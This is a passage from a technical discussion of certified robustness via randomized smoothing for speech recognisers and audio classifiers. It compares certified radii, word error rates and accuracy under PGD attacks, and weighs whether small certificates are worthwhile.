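Finding the best y for each set of caps would require solving one semidefinite program per frame, which would take about 12 minutes for the two-second command at the 2020 laptop speed. The projection's advantage would probably shrink, since the largest caps would fall on coefficients it keeps.

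Certifying features or encoder outputs avoids the difficult early stages of the model. In Shamsaie and Modarressi's dialogue test, smoothing the encoder's vectors certified 47.0% of decisions, compared with 31.5% for smoothing the input. The 47.0% covers only changes to the vectors, so this method suits a system where the attacker can alter stored features but not the recording, an unusual situation for speech.

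Smoothing the waveform works with any recogniser but increases its errors. Olivier and Raj measured this on LibriSpeech, where noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 raised DeepSpeech2's word error rate from 9.7% to 63%. Training on noisy speech and voting over 16 copies brought it down to 12%. A transformer's word error rate rose from 5.7% to 35%, and speech enhancement with voting reduced that to 15%.

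The proven benefit would be small. At this noise level, 10,000 copies can certify a property of the transcript within a radius of at most 0.064. For ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, that is 0.00016 per sample, or about five steps of a 16-bit recording. The measured benefit was greater. Even after Olivier and Raj adapted their attacks to the defence, they needed perturbations about ten times as large as before to obtain even part of the target sentence. Their defence used 16 transcriptions, while the certificate would need thousands.

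### What a small certificate is worth

One argument for certificates is that accuracy measured under attack can fall when the attack improves. When Wu and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps instead of 10, the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, and a better attack might lower it further. A valid certified share holds against every attack within the stated budget. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* presents such guarantees as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. Even a certified radius of a few integer steps has a modest use, since it guarantees that rounding a recording to 16 bits won't change the classifier's answer.

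Sceptics reply that an attacker can use a larger perturbation or a different kind of change. Shamsaie and Modarressi describe their certified floor as "covering none of the demonstrated attacks". Cullen and colleagues see a security risk in the word "guaranteed", because users may expect more protection than the certificate gives. They add that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

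The spoken-digit results support part of each view. An attacker would choose a cap of 0.002, since attacks of that size defeat the undefended classifier almost every time. Smoothing proves that 40% of clips are safe at essentially the same cap, so the certificate does rule out a real attack. However, smoothing also lowers clean accuracy from 97% to about 45%, while the lighter, uncertified version of AudioPure still classified 84% of clips correctly under the strongest attack tested.

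An attacker who knows about the smoothing can also raise the cap to 0.016. Covering that cap would require an ℓ2 radius of 2.02, but the largest radius provable with 100,000 copies at the lower noise level is 1.9, so the certificate covers no clips at that noise level. A version of AudioPure with five denoising steps still answered correctly on 69% of clips at this cap, but the attack used only ten steps of PGD.
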